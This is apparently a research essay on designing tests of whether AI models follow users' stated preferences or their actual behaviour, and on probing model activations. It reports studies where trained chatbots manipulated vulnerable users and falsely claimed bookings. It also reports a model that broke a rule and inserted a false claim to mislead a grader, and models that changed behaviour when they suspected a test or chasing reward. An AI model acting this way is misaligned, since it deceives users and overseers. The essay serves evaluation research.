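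The strongest evidence against the argument would be a policy that follows the log even though approval rewards the statement. This is a realistic possibility, because strong models can correct some of the errors in a weaker model's labels, and a policy might correct the planted mistakes in the same way. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes the original experiments of this kind, in which a GPT-4-level model recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between itself and its GPT-2-level teacher.

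Before accepting that conclusion, the testers should rule out the possibility that training ended too soon. Some theories of why students outperform weak teachers assume that training stops before the student has learned all the teacher's errors. The testers should therefore run the conflict cases at several points during training. If the reward model has learned a strongly negative weight for length but the policy is still writing long reports, and its approval is still rising, they need to train for longer. If approval has levelled off well below what memos would receive, the policy has not adopted the mistake, at least under that training method.

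Prior knowledge probably affects whether a model learns its overseers' mistake. Harris and colleagues cite an experiment in which strong models recovered more of the truth from weak labels after extra training on related unlabeled material. Testers could train some copies of a model on many examples of useful reports before training them on approval. If those copies don't learn the mistake and the others do, developers would have a partial remedy that takes little effort.

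### Whether a policy can single out mistaken overseers

The nearest precedent shows that a policy can learn to treat a very small group of users differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as drug use or theft, and gave a thumbs-up if it encouraged them to give in. The model gave sensible advice at first but learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

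The researchers then made only 2% of the users reward encouragement, while the rest rewarded good advice. The model learned to recognise the 2% from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while advising almost everyone else properly. It did so even when the descriptions didn't call the vulnerable users gullible.

Overseers' rare mistakes about themselves might survive training in the same way. One version of the proposed experiment should therefore make only 2% of overseers mistaken. Another should remove the profiles, which would make it closer to training on anonymous paid raters.

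Ordinary checks did badly in Williams and colleagues' experiments. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained models scored the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing in safety training, even at 75% of the data, improved the scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice. In another setting, a chatbot learned to falsely tell users it had booked their ticket when the booking system failed. Filtering those conversations out of training stopped the lies, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking.

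Williams and colleagues didn't give their simulated users beliefs about their own preferences that were separate from the preferences themselves. A user who rewards encouragement to take drugs may believe that they want it, or may just enjoy hearing it, so the results can't show whether the AI learned to model users' self-image or only their reactions. Language models also played the users, so nobody could write down the exact rule behind a thumbs-up. The models being trained were small ones from 2024, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

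### Recovering a target that the testers planted

The experiment also assumes that testers can work out what a trained policy follows. Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models whose targets they knew. They trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please users, an automated grader or OpenAI's leadership. They then fine-tuned further copies on invented documents about which coding style each party liked, and reversed the preferences in half of them.

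On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. For example, when the researchers swapped the preferences of the grader and the users, the model trained to please the grader changed how often it used one style by 81 percentage points. But on the other three sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues think it had learned its target poorly, partly because the original model already favoured the grader. Testers who plant a target should therefore confirm that the model has learned it before drawing conclusions from a conflict case.

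Their preliminary tests revealed another problem. When they told models about only one party's preference at a time, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain style and concluded that the leadership did too. A policy that learns only that an overseer believes they like short reports may likewise conclude that they actually like them. The documents have to say both that these overseers believe they prefer one thing and that their behaviour shows they prefer another, and a second copy of the policy should learn the reverse.

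Marks and colleagues had used invented documents in a similar way in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). According to Højmark and colleagues, those documents taught a model what reward models prefer, and the model then behaved accordingly. This is close to a policy that learns an overseer's mistakes and caters to them. But a reward model's quirks aren't beliefs about itself, and in both studies the conflict was between different parties, so neither shows what a policy does when one person's beliefs conflict with that person's preferences.

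### Telling the policy how its overseer judges

Harris and colleagues propose evaluation-conditioned training as a remedy if a policy learns its overseers' mistakes. The method attaches a description of the evaluator to each training example. After training, developers describe a better evaluator than any in the training data, hoping the policy will behave as that evaluator would want.

In their political experiment, they trained a small Llama model on answers written from progressive or conservative viewpoints, each labeled with its viewpoint. At test time they used the label "unbiased", which hadn't appeared in training. An AI judge rated 64.8% of the answers even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels and 49.4% for one trained with shuffled labels. The original model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels recovered a little under half of the drop seen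 when training without them. The judge came from the same family as the model that wrote the training answers, which may have affected the scores.

The rewards in their arithmetic experiment help explain why descriptions can work. The model received a fixed reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 for accepting one, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was. If the evaluators were evenly spread in suggestibility, accepting and rejecting wrong answers had the same average reward, so a model without information about its evaluator had no incentive to reject them. The description let a model predict when rejecting them would earn more.

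The proposed experiment could easily include a similar condition. The testers would label each approval with its λ, train the policy only on values between 0.5 and 1, and then give it a label of λ = 0. If the policy then switched to following the log, it would have learned to separate the overseer's beliefs from their preferences without training on approval that followed preferences alone.

Harris and colleagues knew exactly how suggestible their evaluators were, and the testers would know λ because they chose it. Developers who train on real people don't know λ, but they do know whether an approval came from a quick click, a checklist or a review a month later. A useful follow-up would replace the exact values with these rough labels.

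### How the experiment could mislead

The planted mistake may be too easy to learn. A policy needs only one rule, "believe the statement", to win full approval from every overseer in the self-image condition. Real people's beliefs about their own preferences are vaguer and often partly right. The manager may be correct about routine updates and wrong only about quarterly reviews, and may have mentioned their taste once, in an old email about something else. Harder versions of the experiment should limit each mistake to certain topics and place the statement among irrelevant ones.

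Evidence from real people suggests that this could make a large difference. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to try models trained on the original ratings. People preferred a model with a learned adjustment for each person to a generic one, but that model did only marginally better than one trained on everyone's ratings combined. If training picks up so little about individuals from real ratings, it may also miss most of their individual mistakes, though it would still learn the mistakes that many people share.

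The policy may also guess that it is being tested. A profile in which someone claims to love short reports but opens only long ones looks like a puzzle, and a capable model may send the long report because that answer seems clever. The testers would then count it as a preference tracker. Højmark and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they put the conflict directly in the prompt. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that, and GPT-5.5 treated the contrast between grader and user as a test. Testers can read the policy's reasoning where it is available and ask separate copies of the policy what each case is for. They should report results with and without the cases that the copies recognise as tests.

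Finally, people are less consistent than a program. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of AI responses twice, three days apart, and preferred the same response both times in only 68% of 75 comparisons. An overseer that picks its favoured output 80% of the time would agree with itself at the same rate, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The testers can therefore make the simulated overseer pick the other output at random 20% of the time. This would weaken the training signal, much as Wu's reversed labels did, but wouldn't change which output the overseer favours.

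However, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that human inconsistency in two datasets of judgements leaned in particular directions rather than being purely random. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale and changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

A lean of this kind could reverse the experiment's result. With λ = 0.6 and s = −1, the weight on length is −0.2 and the policy should write memos. If overseers also unthinkingly favor longer answers, and this adds 0.3, the weight becomes +0.1 and the policy writes long reports. It would look like a preference tracker, but only because the lean happened to match the overseers' actual preference. The testers should add such leans in both directions.

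Replacing the program with a language model wouldn't solve this. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people and found the simulated ones too cooperative, too alike and too generous with praise. Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each of their 530 participants. The simulation ranked the models in roughly the same order as the participants did overall, but it predicted individual judgements far less accurately than was possible given how consistent people's own judgements were. Simulated overseers are therefore better suited to comparing training methods than to predicting what an assistant will learn from any one manager.

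## Testing existing assistants with conflicting evidence about a user

Most people who want to test an assistant can't retrain it. A company that buys access to a finished model, for example, controls only the model's input. It can still run a simpler test by giving the assistant a person's description of their preferences and a record of their past choices, picking tasks where the two favour different outputs, and checking which one the assistant follows.

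The manager's description would be "I like short reports" and the record would be the file server's log. If the assistant reads both and then sends a short memo, it has followed the description rather than the record.

### Setting up the test

The tester runs each task in four separate conversations. The assistant sees only the description in the first, only the record in the second, both in the third, and neither in the fourth. If the description alone leads to a memo and the record alone leads to a long report, the two sources conflict on that task, and the third conversation shows which one the assistant follows.

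The conversation with neither source shows what the assistant does by default. If the default output happened to match the description in 80 of 100 conflicts, an assistant that ignored everything it read about the person would seem to follow the description 80% of the time.

A tester can avoid this problem by reversing each source separately. The invented figures below give the share of tasks on which an assistant sends a memo.

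| | Record favours memos | Record favours long reports |
|---|---|---|
| Person says they like memos | 95% | 70% |
| Person says they like long reports | 35% | 5% |

Reversing only the description changes the share of memos by an average of 62.5 points (60 in one column and 65 in the other). Reversing only the record changes it by an average of 27.5 points. In the two cells where the description and the record conflict, the assistant follows the description an average of 67.5% of the time (70% and 65%).

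The tester should report both effects along with this follow rate, because the rate depends only on the difference between the two effects. An assistant that gives both sources a lot of weight and one that ignores both would each score about 50%.

The SycoDrift tests showed that a profile alone can make assistants agree with users more, so the tester should present each source in the same tone and at a similar length in every conversation that includes it. The tester should also vary which source comes first.

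### The lottery experiment

Ellis and Huang ran something close to this test with real people. In early 2026, they asked 267 adults in the United States to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, such as a guaranteed payment and a chance of a larger one. With these choices still in view, each person wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them. They then made 13 new choices, without knowing that the researchers would compare these with the agents' choices. A bonus depended on one randomly drawn decision, which could be the person's own or an agent's, so people had a reason to write useful prompts.

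The researchers used Claude Opus 4.5 to set up two agents for each person, one given the person's earlier choices and the other given the prompt. The agent with the earlier choices picked the same lottery as the person 74% of the time, and the agent with the prompt did so 71% of the time, a small but statistically significant difference. An agent with no information about the person matched the person's choice 65% of the time. Two earlier choices could be as useful as the whole prompt, provided they weren't from the easiest questions.

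People may have known what they liked but left some of it out of their prompts. When Claude wrote the prompt from the same 13 choices, the resulting agent matched people 73% of the time, a rate statistically indistinguishable from that of the agent given the choices themselves. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, while people's averaged 239. Someone who writes "go for the highest chance of winning" may know that they would make exceptions and just not list them.

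The prompts were least useful for people whose choices often broke the rules of expected utility, the standard economic theory of choice under risk. Among people who never broke those rules in the researchers' tests, the two agents did about equally well. Ellis and Huang suggest that unusual preferences are harder to put into words. An assistant that gets such a person wrong may be guessing at what the description left out, whereas a self-image tracker follows what the person believes about themselves.

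People misjudged how well their prompts described them, which helps explain why the share who picked the more accurate agent (56%, excluding ties) was not clearly better than guessing. Most people picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the problem was that their expectations were wrong. Those who picked the agent with their prompt believed on average that it predicted them better, but it predicted them worse.

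### When the prompt and the choices disagreed

For Claude, the two agents picked different lotteries in 25% of cases. An agent given both the prompt and the choices sided with the prompt in 67% of those cases. For GPT-5.4, the two agents disagreed in 28% of cases, and an agent given both sources sided with the prompt in 49% of those.

Ellis and Huang suggest that this difference comes from training. In their account, Anthropic's training on written principles prioritizes what users say they want in a way that OpenAI's training on human feedback doesn't. They didn't test this explanation. The two models differ in many other ways, and each percentage comes from a different set of disagreements. A proper test would be to train copies of one model by each method and give them the same conflicts.

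The 67% also looks more worrying than it is, because the choices weren't a much better guide than the prompt when the two disagreed. There were only two lotteries in each pair, so whenever the agents disagreed, exactly one of them was right. Let d be the share of disagreements in which the agent with the choices was right. Its overall lead of three points must come entirely from those cases:

0.25 × (d − (1 − d)) = 0.03

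This gives d = 0.56, so the prompt was right in about 44% of disagreements. If Claude had been equally likely to side with the prompt whether the prompt was right or wrong, it would have been right in about 48% of disagreements, compared with 56% if it had always followed the choices. That would lower its accuracy across all the lotteries by only two percentage points.

Many of these disagreements were therefore probably noise, not cases where someone was wrong about themselves. Thirteen choices is a small sample, and people don't always choose consistently. To find out whether an assistant tracks a user's self-image instead of their actual preferences, a tester needs cases where a separate measure of those preferences confirms the conflict.

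### How many conflicts the test needs

Suppose an assistant really follows descriptions in 65% of conflicts. The tester wants an 80% chance of detecting that this differs from 50%, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If p is the true follow rate, the number of conflict cases needed is about

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

For p = 0.65, this comes to 85. If a quarter of the tasks produce a conflict, as in the lottery experiment, the tester has to start with about 340 tasks.

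| True follow rate | Conflict cases needed | Tasks needed if a quarter conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 29 | 116 |
| 65% | 85 | 340 |
| 60% | 194 | 776 |
| 55% | About 780 | About 3,100 |

Comparing two assistants takes more cases, because both follow rates are uncertain. A tester would need about 117 conflict cases for each assistant to tell a follow rate of 67% from one of 49%. Ellis and Huang had more than 800 for each model.

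The formula treats every case as independent, but cases from the same person usually aren't. If someone writes a firm, detailed description, the assistant may follow it every time. With 13 tasks per person, a quarter of which conflict, each person supplies just over three conflict cases. If the results for the same person have a correlation of 0.3, the tester needs about 142 conflict cases instead of 85, and 44 people instead of 26. Recruiting more people is usually better than giving each person more tasks.

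### What models assume about people in general

An assistant with little evidence about someone has to rely on assumptions about what people are like. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested these assumptions in models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. It asked the models to predict what a person would pick, using 9,831 choices between gambles for which the share of people who had picked each option was known.

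When the models reasoned step by step, they mostly predicted that people would take the gamble with the highest average payout. GPT-4o's predictions correlated with that rule at 0.94 and with people's real choices at 0.61, but those choices correlated with the rule at only 0.48. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys, rather than people, would choose, its predictions became less rational and closer to what people had done.

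People make a similar mistake about each other. In an earlier psychology experiment, participants saw 47 choices that someone else had made between sets of sweets, and ranked them by how strongly each one suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. The participants reasoned as if the person had chosen almost perfectly rationally. Liu and colleagues gave the models the same task, and GPT-4o's ranking correlated with the participants' at 0.97.

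These models therefore seem to have learned more about how people expect others to behave than about how people actually behave. If that carries over to the manager's case, an assistant may believe a manager who says "I like short reports" partly because it assumes that sensible people know what they like and act accordingly. Liu and colleagues suggest that human ratings may push models towards people's expectations, while training on human writing may push them towards people's actual behaviour, but they didn't compare models trained in these ways. Their experiments also concern what people think of others, which may differ from what people think of themselves.

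Nobody seems to have repeated the prediction test on 2026 models. The nearest follow-up is *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), which examined the models' own choices between gambles. Leading reasoning models chose almost as a perfectly rational agent would. They were consistent when choosing between gains and between losses, whereas people were far less consistent with losses. This doesn't show how well the models would predict people's choices, because a model that chooses rationally can still predict that people won't.

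The lottery experiment is somewhat reassuring on this point. Given 13 of a person's choices, Claude Opus 4.5 predicted their later choices about as well as a standard economic model fitted to the same data, which scored 75%. Newer models may still start from an idealised picture of people, but they can evidently use a record of someone's choices when they have one.

A tester can check for this bias by asking the assistant to predict what people who haven't described themselves will do. If it also predicts that these people will use memos, even though their records point to long reports, the manager's description can't be the cause.

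### Respecting a wish or misreading a person

An assistant may follow a user's self-description because it respects the user's wishes. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of someone learning a new subject who keeps asking for direct answers. Suppose this person has also told the assistant that they want to work things out for themselves. Their past requests suggest that the assistant should give them the answers, but most people would probably think it better to follow the self-description, because the requests reflect a habit the person is trying to break. The paper leaves open which preference should take priority when people behave in ways they might not endorse on reflection.

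A high follow rate is therefore ambiguous. An agent that followed the prompt might have thought the prompt was more accurate, or it might have known the person would choose differently and followed the prompt anyway. The lottery experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because the researchers used each agent's answer both as its decision on the person's behalf and as its prediction of what the person would choose.

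To separate these, the tester can ask for a prediction and an action in different conversations. In one, the assistant reads the manager's description and the file log, then answers "Which report will this manager go back to most often next month?" In the other, it reads the same material and writes this week's report.

| Predicts the manager will use | Sends | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
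| The long report | The long report | It follows the manager's actual preference, as measured by use |
| The memo | The memo | It believes the manager's description |
| The long report | The memo | It knows the description is a poor guide to use, but follows it anyway |
| The memo | The long report | Its default is to write long reports, or it answered inconsistently |

The most informative case is an assistant that predicts the long report but sends the memo. It knows how the manager behaves, so the memo can't be the result of a mistake about that. This resembles the agent in Friedl and colleagues' theorem, which believes one answer but gives another because the evaluator will reward it.

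An assistant that predicts that the manager will prefer the memo, and sends it, is also tracking the manager's self-image, but it needs a different remedy. Better evidence about the manager might be enough to correct it. An assistant that already predicts correctly but sends the memo anyway needs a reason to act on its prediction.

The tester must keep the two conversations separate, because an assistant that has just predicted the manager will use the long report may send one to be consistent. The tester should also ask for the prediction on behalf of a researcher, because an assistant that expects the manager to read its prediction might flatter the manager there too. Comparing the predictions with what the manager later does will show whether the assistant understood the record.

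It helps to also ask the assistant to predict which report the manager will rate more highly when it arrives. An assistant that expects the manager to use the long report but rate the memo more highly is distinguishing approval from use. If it then sends the memo, the tester knows that it chose the output it expected to be rated more highly, but doesn't yet know whether it did so to win approval.

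The assistant may also have a better option than silently choosing one report. It could send the memo and add, "You often go back to the longer reports. Would you like one this week?" An assistant that respects the manager's wishes has more reason to mention the discrepancy than one that seeks only a high rating, because mentioning it lets the manager make an informed choice. Testers should allow free replies in some cases and record how often the assistant mentions the conflict. Silence is weaker evidence than a mention, since many assistants avoid interrupting a routine task with questions.

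### Changing who judges the result

To help distinguish an assistant that sends the memo out of respect from one that is seeking approval, the tester can vary who scores the work while keeping the manager as the reader. The scorer should affect the assistant's choice only if it is seeking approval. In one version, the manager will rate the report when it arrives. In another, an analyst will score it a month later by checking whether it contained the figures the manager looked up. In a third, nobody will score it.

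These are the predictions for an assistant that has correctly predicted that the manager will use the long report:

| Who scores the report | Assistant that respects stated wishes | Assistant that seeks approval | Preference tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager, on arrival | Memo | Memo | Long report |
| An analyst, from records of use | Memo | Long report | Long report |
| Nobody | Memo | Either | Long report |

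Suppose an assistant sends the memo in 80% of conflicts when the manager is the judge and in 35% when the analyst is. Respect for the manager's wishes can't easily explain that drop, since those wishes are the same in both cases. If the figures were 80% and 78%, it would be more plausible that the assistant does what the manager asked. The tester would need about 138 conflict cases with each judge to have a good chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 65%.

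The assistant might also take the analyst's interest in figures as a hint that the company wants more of them, and reasonably decide that this outweighs the manager's taste. Another version should therefore mention that an analyst records which figures the manager looks up, but say that nobody will use the records to score the report. If the assistant switches to long reports in that version too, it is responding to the hint.

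An assistant that changes its answers depending on who is judging might not want approval for its own sake. It may have learned that scoring instructions usually describe a task's purpose, as they often do in ordinary work. The result shows that the assistant's outputs depend on the judge, which is what a developer most needs to know, but it doesn't show why.

The assistant may also realise that it is being tested, particularly when the prompt states who will score it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that a model may change its behaviour according to what it thinks the evaluator wants, which can make a problem look larger or smaller than it is. In one OpenAI study, models prone to this kind of reasoning respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, but models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. A conflict test may therefore be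 more reliable for ranking assistants than for estimating how often any of them will follow a mistaken description in real use.

Testers can make the cases less obvious by putting each piece of information where it would normally appear. For example, the line about scoring could go in the project notes.

### Looking inside the model

Asking an assistant for its prediction is useful only if it reports what it has inferred. Its written reasoning might help, but is becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An assistant could therefore infer that the manager relies on long reports and never mention it.

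Researchers can look for such knowledge in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built small models in which they knew what to look for. They trained the models to answer questions correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" appeared. In the addition task, for example, the models learned to accept a sum in Bob's prompts only if its first digit was one too high.

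The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict an answer from the model's activations, on only Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones, where the model's output was often wrong. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a true statement above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best method scored 0.79, while a probe trained to give Bob's answers scored 0.53 and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The models had kept a usable representation of the right answer while giving the wrong one.

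A similar probe might show whether an assistant represents the manager's actual preference while it sends memos. But if the tester trained the probe only on people who are right about what they like, it could learn either what they use or what they say they like. Mallen and colleagues had the same problem: a probe trained on Alice's prompts could learn either the correct answer or whatever the model was about to output. In their models, probes on the middle layers mostly found the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the output.

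For preferences, the tester can reduce the ambiguity by training the probe on conflict cases about some people and testing it on cases about others. The probe should also be tested on new topics, so that it can't succeed just by recognising file logs. Even a successful probe would show only that the information is present. The assistant might represent the manager's use of long reports without that affecting what it sends.

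Mallen and colleagues also recorded the probes' normal readings on Alice's easy questions and flagged anything unusual, without looking for a particular answer. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with a score of up to 0.95. A tester could use this method to flag cases where an assistant handles a conflict differently from an ordinary request, but not to learn why. A contradictory profile is itself unusual, so a flag might mean only that the assistant had detected the contradiction.

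Newer tools describe a model's activations in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in ordinary text and another to reconstruct the activation from that text alone (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Descriptions earned a higher reward when the reconstruction was closer to the original activation.

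In one of their cases, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had wrongly concluded that the user was really a Russian speaker, well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

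The tool also picked up unspoken thoughts about scoring. Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a task, but it used one anyway and added a line to its code claiming that it hadn't. The descriptions suggested that it added the line to mislead a grader, though it never mentioned this in its output. In a simpler test, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number while a hidden instruction showed that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and converted the edit back into a change in the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often.

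The same method could help with the telling case. Suppose an assistant sends the manager a short report, and predictions that the manager will rate it highly repeatedly appear in the descriptions. The tester could replace those predictions with mentions of the analyst's score and see whether the assistant switches to the long report. If it does, and a random change of the same size doesn't cause the switch, the expected rating probably influenced the choice. If it doesn't, the edit may have failed, since a similar edit to a rhyme in a poem worked only about half the time.

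These descriptions often contain false details, which is their main weakness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even where the specifics are invented. For instance, a description of a passage about a Korean dynasty might name a king whom the passage never mentions. This is a serious problem for detecting self-image tracking, because the tool may confuse "the manager likes short reports" with "the manager believes they like short reports."

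Testers can partly guard against this by counting how often a claim recurs, since claims that appear at several points in the text are more likely to be true. They should also run the tool on matching cases where the manager is right about themselves. If the descriptions mention a mistaken manager just as often in those cases, they aren't evidence about the conflict. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools of this kind, but that the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. For now, testers should mainly use these tools to suggest explanations, then check those explanations by changing the description, the record or the judge.
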